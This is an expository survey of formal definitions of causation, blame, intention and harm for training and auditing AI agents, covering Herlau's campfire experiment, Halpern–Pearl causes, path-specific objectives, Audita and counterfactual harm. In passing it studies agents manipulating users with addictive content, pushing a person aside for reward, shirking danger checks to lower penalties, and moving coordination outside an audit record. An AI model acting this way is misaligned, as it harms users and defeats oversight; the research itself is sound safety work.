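In Herlau's example of an overdetermined fire, Albert camps unsafely and the pyromaniac also acts. The experiment seldom produces that case because a fire ends the episode. If Albert camps unsafely and starts a fire before the pyromaniac acts, the record contains A = 2 and P = 0. Changing A then prevents the fire in the causal model, so the unsafe campfire is an ordinary but-for cause. If the pyromaniac acts first, his act is the but-for cause.

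The program needs more than the but-for test only when both act in the same step. With reliable actions, that can happen in about one unsafe run in ten. If a simpler program used only the but-for test and did not blame the agent in any of those runs, unsafe camping would still be worth about 20 − 0.9 × 98.9, or −69, compared with about 10 for safe camping, so the agent would learn the same policy.

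The but-for test succeeds here only because the record stops at the fire. If someone replayed the simulation with Albert at the safe site, the forest would still burn a few steps later. Stopping the record at the fire holds fixed that the pyromaniac has not acted, much as the analysis of Batman's heart attack held fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Identifying the cause therefore depends partly on the choice of when an episode ends.

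The choice of definition would matter more in a task where overdetermined fires were common. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the cause of such a fire is the pair of events together, so Herlau's blame formula would apply to the moment when both have happened, which the agent controls only in part. A designer could instead blame the agent for events that are parts of causes. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the older one, so this approach would never blame the agent for an event that the older definition does not count as a cause.

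The causal model matters still more, and Herlau's method takes it as given, along with the rule that connects it to the agent's states. Suppose the designer adds a variable B, which equals 1 if Albert camps unsafely and the pyromaniac does not act, and rewrites the fire equation so that F is 1 if P = 1 or B = 1. The new model predicts a fire in the same cases as the old one. But when both men act, the pyromaniac's act is now the only cause under every version of the definition, and unsafe camping is not even part of a cause. Halpern gives this construction for lightning and a dropped match. A designer setting penalties can therefore excuse the agent completely by changing the model in a way that seems harmless.

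A related difficulty arises when one variable covers events at different times. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and whose camping would start a fire in June. If one variable covers both possible fires, the equations are circular and imply that setting a fire in June would cause the camper to go camping at the start of that month. Separate variables for May and June remove the error. Herlau's single fire variable does not make the equations circular, but it treats a fire now and a fire ten steps later as the same outcome. With separate variables, unsafe camping would be a but-for cause of the early fire even if the pyromaniac was certain to start a later one.

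An agent might learn some of this structure. *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis* (Herlau and Larsen, 2022) describes a method that finds causal variables from experience by maximizing a target other than the expected return. The method found meaningful variables in a simulated environment. Someone would still have to decide which learned variables represent harm.

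### Avoiding blame and preventing harm

In Herlau's experiment, the forest burns in every episode under both policies. The method changes who burns it, and in exchange Albert gives up 10 units of reward on the original scale. Anyone who judges conduct only by its results would call this a loss. To Herlau, defining good behavior as reward maximization is an extreme form of utilitarianism, and an agent that starts a fire deserves blame even if the forest would have burned anyway.

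The objection is harder to dismiss when the agent could prevent or limit the harm. The trained agent loses 0.2 units instead of 100 when the pyromaniac starts a fire, so it has almost no incentive to stop him. This causes no harm in the experiment because none of the agent's actions affects him.

Suppose Albert could call a ranger, who would delay the pyromaniac's fire from 10 steps to 100. The longest available delay would then be 100 steps, so camping safely without calling would carry blame of 1 − 10/100, or 0.9. When the forest burned, Albert would receive a penalty of 90 units, nearly as large as the penalty for burning it himself. So if the designer adds this action, the agent goes from having no reason to stop the pyromaniac to having one almost as strong as its reason not to start a fire. Many people would put the duty to intervene somewhere between these extremes.

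*RLVP* (2026), a study of how to add penalties that a program can verify, recommends penalizing what an agent does and never what it fails to do. It also warns against training on a penalty alone. When agents got no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, as they settled on useless behavior that incurred no penalty. Herlau's camper avoids this problem because it gets 10 units for safe camping, without which it would have no reason to leave home.

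Herlau does not present the method as a complete account of morality, and calls its view of blame rudimentary compared with those in philosophy. The formula ignores how much the agent would have had to give up to act differently, which *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) includes in its definition of blame. In Herlau's method, this sacrifice influences which action the agent chooses but not how much blame it gets. Herlau names intention as an obvious next addition.

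### Later work on causes and learning

Most later work that brings actual causation into reinforcement learning has had other aims. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from. A robot learning to push a block gains little from attempts in which it never touched the block. The method learns to predict how objects move, then removes one object from the prediction and checks whether another would have moved differently. Keeping only the experiences in which the robot's actions affected the block made learning up to four times as efficient. The test is simpler than the Halpern–Pearl definition because the only alternative it considers for each object is that object's absence.

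*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) comes closer to Herlau's purpose. It aims to identify actual causes from data, and suggests that a system that could infer "I caused injury to this person" would offer a way to check and enforce alignment. Other researchers look for causes after a failure. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) uses the Halpern–Pearl definition to repair control systems with learned components. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds probabilistic causes of safety violations in two standard control tasks and a simulated F-16 autopilot, but leaves training agents to future work.

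Herlau's combination of cause and control has a parallel in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which trains agents to follow norms. Circumstances can cancel, or "defeat", a norm, and an agent might bring about those circumstances to escape it. The method uses Q-learning to track violations and defeats, and distinguishes defeats the agent caused from those with external causes.

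Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train simulated cars to merge onto a busy road, using a measure of responsibility based on risk instead of actual causation. For each action a car could take, a learned model generates possible futures for that car and for others. The action's risk is the average predicted cost of the worst of these futures. A car's responsibility is how much riskier its action was than what a safer reference policy would have done. Negative differences count as zero, so a car cannot offset a danger to one vehicle by making another safer. At the next update, the cars with the most responsibility must reduce their risk the most, as far as the learning algorithm can in one step.

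In dense traffic, the success rate was 66% higher and the crash rate 56% lower than those of the best competing method on each metric. The system also rewards cars for helping one another and checks each update against safety limits, so these gains cannot be attributed to the responsibility measure alone. Herlau's agent is penalized only if the forest burns, whereas these cars are penalized for avoidable risks even when no crash follows. A designer can therefore correct a dangerous habit before it does any damage, without determining what caused a particular accident.

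## Shared responsibility, foresight and intention

A penalty that depends only on causation is the same for a vote in a landslide as for a vote that broke a tie. It also leaves out what the agent could foresee, what it would have given up by acting differently, and what it was trying to achieve. Researchers have defined other quantities to fill these gaps, most of them based on the Halpern–Pearl definition.

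### Dividing responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted for the opponent, the count would have been 6–5 and any remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's responsibility falls to 1/501. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure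 matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

The degrees of responsibility add up to about 1.8 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a whole.

A common objection is that responsibility shrinks as agents are added. Suppose n campers light unsafe campfires at the same moment, and any one fire would burn down the forest. Each camper has responsibility 1/n. If a designer multiplies Herlau's penalty of 100 by this degree, each camper loses 100/n. The unsafe site is worth 10 more than the safe one, so with 11 or more campers the penalty is less than 10, and each camper does better by using the unsafe site even though the forest burns.

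The degree of responsibility also depends on the causal model. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle. If the model includes only who threw, the child whose rock arrives first has responsibility 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, her responsibility is 1, because we can hold fixed that the other rock did not hit. If the modeller rules out the possibility that an accurate throw misses, her responsibility is 1/2 again.

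### What the agent could foresee

Responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. For an agent acting under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting:

blame = Σ P(M, u) × responsibility in (M, u)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks. Nobody knows who has the live bullets. The marksman who has them bears responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others bear 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. (Herlau uses the word "blame" for something simpler, the extent to which an action hastened an event.)

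Blame can be calculated from the probabilities the agent assigned or from those it should have assigned. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's blame is 0 under the doctor's own beliefs but high under the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. In training, an agent penalized according to its own beliefs could lower the penalty by not checking for dangers.

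Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and accept that a moral verdict needs both.

### The cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner add alternatives in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They first measure how much more likely action a made the outcome φ than an alternative a′ would have:

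δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more, where c is the cost of an action:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The agent's blameworthiness for φ is the highest value over all the alternatives. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than any action's cost. A larger N makes cost reduce blameworthiness less.

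Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Compared with saving Tom, doing nothing raised Tom's probability of dying from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. If Bob's death has a cost of 95 and doing nothing has a cost of 0, his blameworthiness is 0.05 with N = 100 but 0.905 with N = 1000. The formula can accommodate the intuition that Bob is not to blame, but only if the modeller chooses a small enough N.

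An agent has a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die unless someone pulls a lever. Pulling it would not help five of them but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. Ignoring costs, someone who does not pull the lever has blameworthiness 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five.

However, this measure again allows the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a third man, Black, would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death. But if Black was certain to succeed, δ is 0 and so is Jones's blameworthiness. They reply that it is rarely reasonable to be certain that a backup would succeed, and that if Black had a 90% chance of success, δ would be 0.1.

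The reply does not help with Herlau's forest, where the pyromaniac is sure to start a fire eventually. Albert's blameworthiness for burning the forest is 0 unless the designer treats an early fire and a later one as different outcomes.

The same subtraction lowers the blameworthiness of individuals in a group. If every fisherman in a fishery expects the others to overfish, none of them expects his own restraint to save the stock, so each has low blameworthiness when it collapses. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest dividing the group's blame using Chockler and Halpern's degrees, but leave the details to further research.

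### Means and side effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by considering what the agent would have done if an effect had been guaranteed. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

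Formally, an agent doing a intends to affect the variables O if some set O′ containing O satisfies

E[u | do(a)] ≤ max E[u | do(a′), O′ ← values under a]

and no smaller part of O′ does. Here u is the agent's utility and the maximum is over a reference set of alternative actions a′. The larger set is needed when an agent has several sufficient reasons. If Louis wanted both people dead and either death would justify the bomb, only guaranteeing both deaths would stop him.

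Under a further condition, the particular outcome that the agent intends must be the best one it considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends a cure, even if the patient dies in the operation.

The standard test is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. For each effect, the table shows what would happen if that effect were guaranteed and the agent did not pull the lever.

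| Version | Guaranteed effect | Result without pulling | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | Nobody dies | yes |
| Side track | The man dies | All six die | no |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | Only the man dies | yes |
| Loop | The man dies | All six die | no |

The doctrine of double effect permits an action with a bad effect if the agent intends the good effect, does not intend the bad one as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. Pulling the lever passes this test in the side-track version. In the loop version, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but not to kill him, so the verdict depends on whether being hit itself counts as the bad effect.

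It also depends on the model. If one variable covers both the collision and the death, killing the man is the means of stopping the trolley, and the doctrine forbids it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop case, which fits the single-variable model better.

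The choice of reference set can also change which effects count as intended. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both effects. If the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

### Reading intention from behavior

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt this definition to trained systems and correct two faults in it. Both faults appear with a recommender that earns reward when people keep watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the recommender but one it cannot influence. The 2018 definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch in this case, but not when it shows them addictive content to keep them watching.

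Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in chosen contexts and require the set of contexts to be as small as possible, which excludes contexts where the user would have watched anyway. An agent can therefore intend only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility.

Because a trained system's model of the world is hard to examine, they also give a behavioral test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was at least part of its reason for acting. The two definitions agree when the system acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

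Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When researchers placed the coin in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and kept heading right. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it intended to get the coin. A complete test would also have to guarantee every relevant combination of outcomes, which they call infeasible in practice.

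Tests on the language model GPT-4 show how the method can mislead. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The same reasoning would suggest that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

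Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the observer's model of the situation differed from GPT-4's and GPT-4 never had the intention. Or it may have understood all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The behavior alone is consistent with both explanations. Penalizing harmful intentions would therefore require a model of both the agent and the world, and an error in either could lead to punishing an innocent action or excusing a harmful one.

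In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) analyzes an agent's intention after an incident, using numerical measures of how much power the agent had over the outcome and how far its behavior served that outcome. The analysis supplements evidence from the incident with generated counterfactual scenarios.

### Removing the incentive

Instead of detecting a bad intention, a designer can try to train an agent that has no reason to form it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent is trained to maximize only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate state. To evaluate an action, the program computes

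U(a, Z under ā),

the return if the agent takes action a while the delicate state Z develops as it would have under a default action ā.

In the first example, an agent must reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1. The short path would bring 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing appears to achieve nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path.

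A penalty for barging would have worked just as well here. The method is meant for cases where designers cannot say which changes to penalize, such as changes in what people like to read.

The second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown, and good recommendations made them more active. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. Their method reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random.

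The drift continued because the method removes the incentive to change the delicate state but does nothing about side effects. If the short path to the ice cream were open but taking it would knock a bystander into the river, the agent would calculate as though the bystander stayed on dry land, and so would take the path. In terms of double effect, the method rules out harm as a means but doesn't weigh harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where unmotivated behavior is unlikely to do damage, which they admit is hard to prove.

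Someone must also draw the causal graph, decide which parts of the state are delicate and choose the default. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects, so computing them requires a simulator or further assumptions.

### Blame within a team

One way to assign blame among agents that act together over many steps is to divide up the reward the team failed to earn. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare methods for doing this. Under the simplest, marginal contribution, an agent's blame is the extra reward the team could have earned if that agent alone had changed its policy. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the gain from correcting an agent's policy over every order in which the agents' policies could be corrected.

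Suppose two robots together lose 10 units of reward. If both had to change to recover it, marginal contribution assigns no blame to either. If either could have recovered it alone, marginal contribution assigns the full 10 to each. The Shapley value assigns 5 to each robot in both cases.

The Shapley value can give an agent more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's result, which would discourage the improvement if blame were used as a training signal. A related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign more blame in total than the team's loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned. They also require that uncertainty about the agents' policies never increase any agent's blame. In their experiments, methods that assigned more of the loss were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

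In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) apply actual causation to teams whose members each see only part of the situation, to explain a particular outcome instead of an average loss. They start from a variant of the bodyguard case in which the assassin poisons the coffee only after seeing the bodyguard add an antidote. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. The paper proposes a new definition that accounts for the information each agent acted on.

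In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to compute responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an arsonist who drops three matches, each sufficient to burn the forest, has a responsibility of only 1/3 for each match. The new methods also correct this, so an agent cannot reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change.

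These results depend on the choice of causal model, since different models can fit the same probabilities but imply different counterfactual outcomes. The search for causes is also slow. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to speed it up by concentrating on the most promising branches.

### Auditing an incident

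Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a system for assigning responsibility after an incident involving several AI agents, robots or human supervisors. Every message between them carries a digital signature and cites the messages it acts on. After an incident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then searches for causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. It gives each cause the degree

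ρ = 1 / (number of events in the cause + number of variables held fixed)

and reruns the incident without the cause to check the result. Two commands that were each sufficient for an accident get 1/2 each.

Audita also counts a missing intervention as a cause, with its own variable, if the omission breached a registered duty. For example, a supervisor's failure to order a halt gets a variable if the supervisor had a duty to order one. This rule avoids blaming all 100 doctors in a hospital for one patient's missed treatment. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the outcome.

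Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and the correct degrees of responsibility. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.159 for Audita. Without the information about duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. With the weakest of three language models, the Shapley value did better than Audita.

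The second test, CulpaBench, consists of simulated incidents based on the causal structures in 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on the benchmark's five main structures. In 300 cases where nobody was at fault, it assigned no blame, but the language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In 74 further incidents, a worker was hurt because nobody issued a required halt, and Audita assigned blame only to the omission.

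The correct answers in both tests come from Chockler and Halpern's degrees combined with the registered duties, the same standard that Audita applies. The low errors therefore show that Audita applies this standard accurately, but not that the standard divides blame fairly. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causal facts the same, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts flipped.

Separating duty from causation protects against one kind of manipulation, in which a malicious agent arranges events so that a rule-abiding agent becomes a genuine cause of harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, the rule-abiding agent's causal responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable.

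Audita needs a complete record and a system it can rerun exactly. When the agents moved 31% of their coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign extra blame to any innocent agent. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause and reaches about a second at eight candidates. On Who&When, a set of 184 existing logs that cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.

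## Harm as a loss compared with a default action

Cause, blame and intention apply to good outcomes as well as bad ones. To decide whether an outcome harmed someone, philosophers most often ask how that person would otherwise have fared. The standard version is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it (Carlson, 2018). Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the comparison with the closest possible world in which the event does not occur. Such accounts remain dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new paper against them by Adam Wingårdh.

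In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem lists five serious objections to the account. One is that the account makes it hard to see how we could harm someone while benefiting them. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life but carelessly damages a nerve. The patient would have died without the operation, so the account implies no overall harm. But the patient is worse off than they would have been after a competent operation.

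Richens and colleagues formally define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action that the modeller specifies, rather than with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The default might be a placebo when assessing a drug, or standard clinical practice when assessing a negligent decision. How to choose the default and what to do when the comparison gives the wrong answer are separate problems.

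### The formula

Let a be the agent's action, x the circumstances it can observe and y the outcome. The utility U(a, x, y) measures how well things go for the person affected. Write ā for the default action and Y_ā for the outcome it would have produced. The harm done is then

harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. Pearl's three-step procedure gives the probability, with the default as the hypothetical action. The "max" sets the harm to zero wherever the person would have been no better off under the default. Reversing the subtraction inside it gives the benefit.

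This formula applies after the outcome is known. To judge an action in advance, we average harm and benefit over its possible outcomes to get expected harm and expected benefit.

For any single person, benefit minus harm is simply the difference in utility between the action and the default, because one of the two is always zero. Averaging gives the first theorem of Richens and colleagues:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit | a] − E[harm | a]

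An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to harm. It will accept one more unit of expected harm for one more unit of expected benefit, even if the harm and the benefit go to different people.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%.

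To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits. Half the patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust. A patient on treatment 2 dies if they are allergic, robust or not. For every 100 patients, the model gives these results:

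| Treatment | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it, but would have lived untreated | Die with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If survival has utility 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so comparing survival rates does not distinguish the two treatments.

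We can also use the model to calculate the harm in individual deaths. Of the 20 patients who die on treatment 2, ten would have lived untreated, so if we know only that a patient took treatment 2 and died, the harm is 0.5. For a patient who died on treatment 1, it is 0.

### A price on harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract it from the utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × harm(a, x, y)

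V is the harm-penalized utility, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent that maximizes the expected value of V accepts another unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. It is indifferent to harm when λ = 0 and would seek harm out if λ were negative. In the example, the expected value of V is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

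Richens and colleagues use the example of an investor named Alice to show that harm aversion is different from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100, so she has about a 16% chance of losing money. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and refund the $80.

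An assistant that maximizes Alice's expected return picks K = 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. It never makes the clever trade, even though the trade can only help Alice, because the trade does not reduce the variance and the assistant is still fully penalized for market swings it did not cause. Instead, it multiplies the investment by 1.6 or more if its risk aversion is low, and cancels the investment if its risk aversion is high. Canceling leaves Alice worse off in the 58% of cases where she would have made more than $80.

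A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The clever trade does no harm, so it incurs no penalty, but the assistant chooses it only if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, just like the assistant that ignores harm. Enlarging the investment brings $13 of expected benefit for every dollar of expected harm, so an assistant that requires less benefit than that per dollar of harm will enlarge it as far as it can. With λ = 10, the assistant accepts an expected harm of about $158.

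### The aripiprazole study

Richens and colleagues also apply their objective to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They use a dose-response curve from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five clinical trials. The average improvement over placebo on a standard symptom scale rises with the dose, peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg a day, then declines slightly.

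When the default is giving no drug and λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Richens and colleagues also report that a dose below the peak can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by 2%.

The percentages make this trade-off look better than it is. Under their formula, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points. Lowering the dose to roughly 16.3 mg cuts that harm by 90%, but it also reduces the average improvement by 0.2 points, more than 40 times the harm avoided. Only an agent with a very large λ would choose the lower dose. Richens and colleagues defend large values by arguing that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm.

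A more serious problem is that the 0.005 points are based on the wrong variances. The formula requires the variance in the drug's effect between patients, but the values that Richens and colleagues enter, 0.03 and 0.10, describe how uncertain Crippa and Orsini were about the average curve. Individual patients varied far more. Within the trial groups, changes in symptom scores had standard deviations of about 18 to 29 points.

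Richens and colleagues also treat the curve's two parameters as independent for simplicity, but Crippa and Orsini report that they are negatively correlated. With the correlation included, the average effect at 19.3 mg is about seven standard errors above zero, and the calculated harm almost disappears. The study shows how to apply the objective but does not estimate how many patients a high dose would harm.

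### Lives traded for less harm

A harm-averse agent might still reject treatment 2 even if it improved. Suppose only 11% of patients were allergic, so that 89% survived. The expected harm would be 0.055, and with λ = 2 the treatment would score 0.78. The agent would choose treatment 1, which scores 0.8, and nine more patients in every 100 would die than with treatment 2.

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud make this objection in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). They write that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a policy chosen by counterfactual criteria than under one chosen by expected outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn reject the approach as "dangerously misguided" and predict that it will do harm in practice.

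*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) illustrates the objection with a game of Russian roulette, an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the more dangerous gun is the default and the outcomes of the two guns are independent. Switching to the safer gun then has a 14.3% chance of saving a player who would have died and an 11.9% chance of killing a player who would have lived. Under the harm-penalized utility, any agent with λ above 0.2 keeps the more dangerous gun.

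Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can support a reasonable choice in another setting. Suppose a judge can release defendants or impose cash bail, and bail lowers the share who are rearrested from 1/6 to 1/7. If a defendant's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of 12% who would not otherwise have been rearrested. A judge might well give extra weight to harm that the state inflicts. On this view, the roulette case is absurd because it assumes a preference that nobody would hold there.

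Amit Sawant and Stensrud raise a different difficulty in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025). They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and compare three options:

- No treatment leads to outcome 1 for a sixth of patients and outcome 4 for the rest.
- Strong antibiotics lead to outcome 2 for half and outcome 5 for half.
- Weak antibiotics lead to outcome 3 for five-sixths and outcome 6 for the rest.

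At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to whichever option helped more patients than it harmed could go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to nothing.

The circle arises because these comparisons count how many patients do worse but not by how much, and take the current treatment as the default each time. An agent with the harm-penalized utility would not cycle through the treatments. All three options have an average rank of 3.5, so if we use the ranks as utilities, any switch brings equal benefit and harm. The penalty then makes the agent stay with whatever treatment it started from. This dependence on the starting point is also awkward. If the default stays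 fixed, each option has a single score and no circle can arise.

Koch and colleagues prove more generally that preferences can depend on both actual and counterfactual outcomes and still satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, as long as the things being ranked include the counterfactual outcomes. This answers the objection that such preferences are incoherent, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should accept nine extra deaths to avoid killing five or six patients who would have lived.

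### The case against factual objectives

Richens and colleagues argue that no objective defined without counterfactuals, such as one that adds a fixed penalty for deaths on treatment 2, reliably provides the benefits of harm aversion. In their argument, an action is strictly harmful if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent can maximize it while taking such an action.

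Their second theorem is that the harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful when λ is positive. An alternative with at least as much utility and less harm than the chosen action would have scored higher, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

The third theorem concerns agents that maximize the person's own utility. Suppose a change in the world leaves the default and some other action with equal expected utility, but the other action harms some people and helps others. The agent has no reason to prefer the default, so it may take the harmful action.

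The fourth theorem extends this to every factual objective. It has four premises:

1. The designer fixes a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. The score may include penalties, safety terms or human ratings.
2. The person cares about outcomes. For the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this premise.
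3. The way outcomes arise can change, either through a different mix of background factors or through a different causal mechanism.
4. After the change, the agent may retrain until it maximizes J perfectly, but the designer does not rewrite J.

The theorem concludes that for every such J there is some change that makes it strictly harmful.

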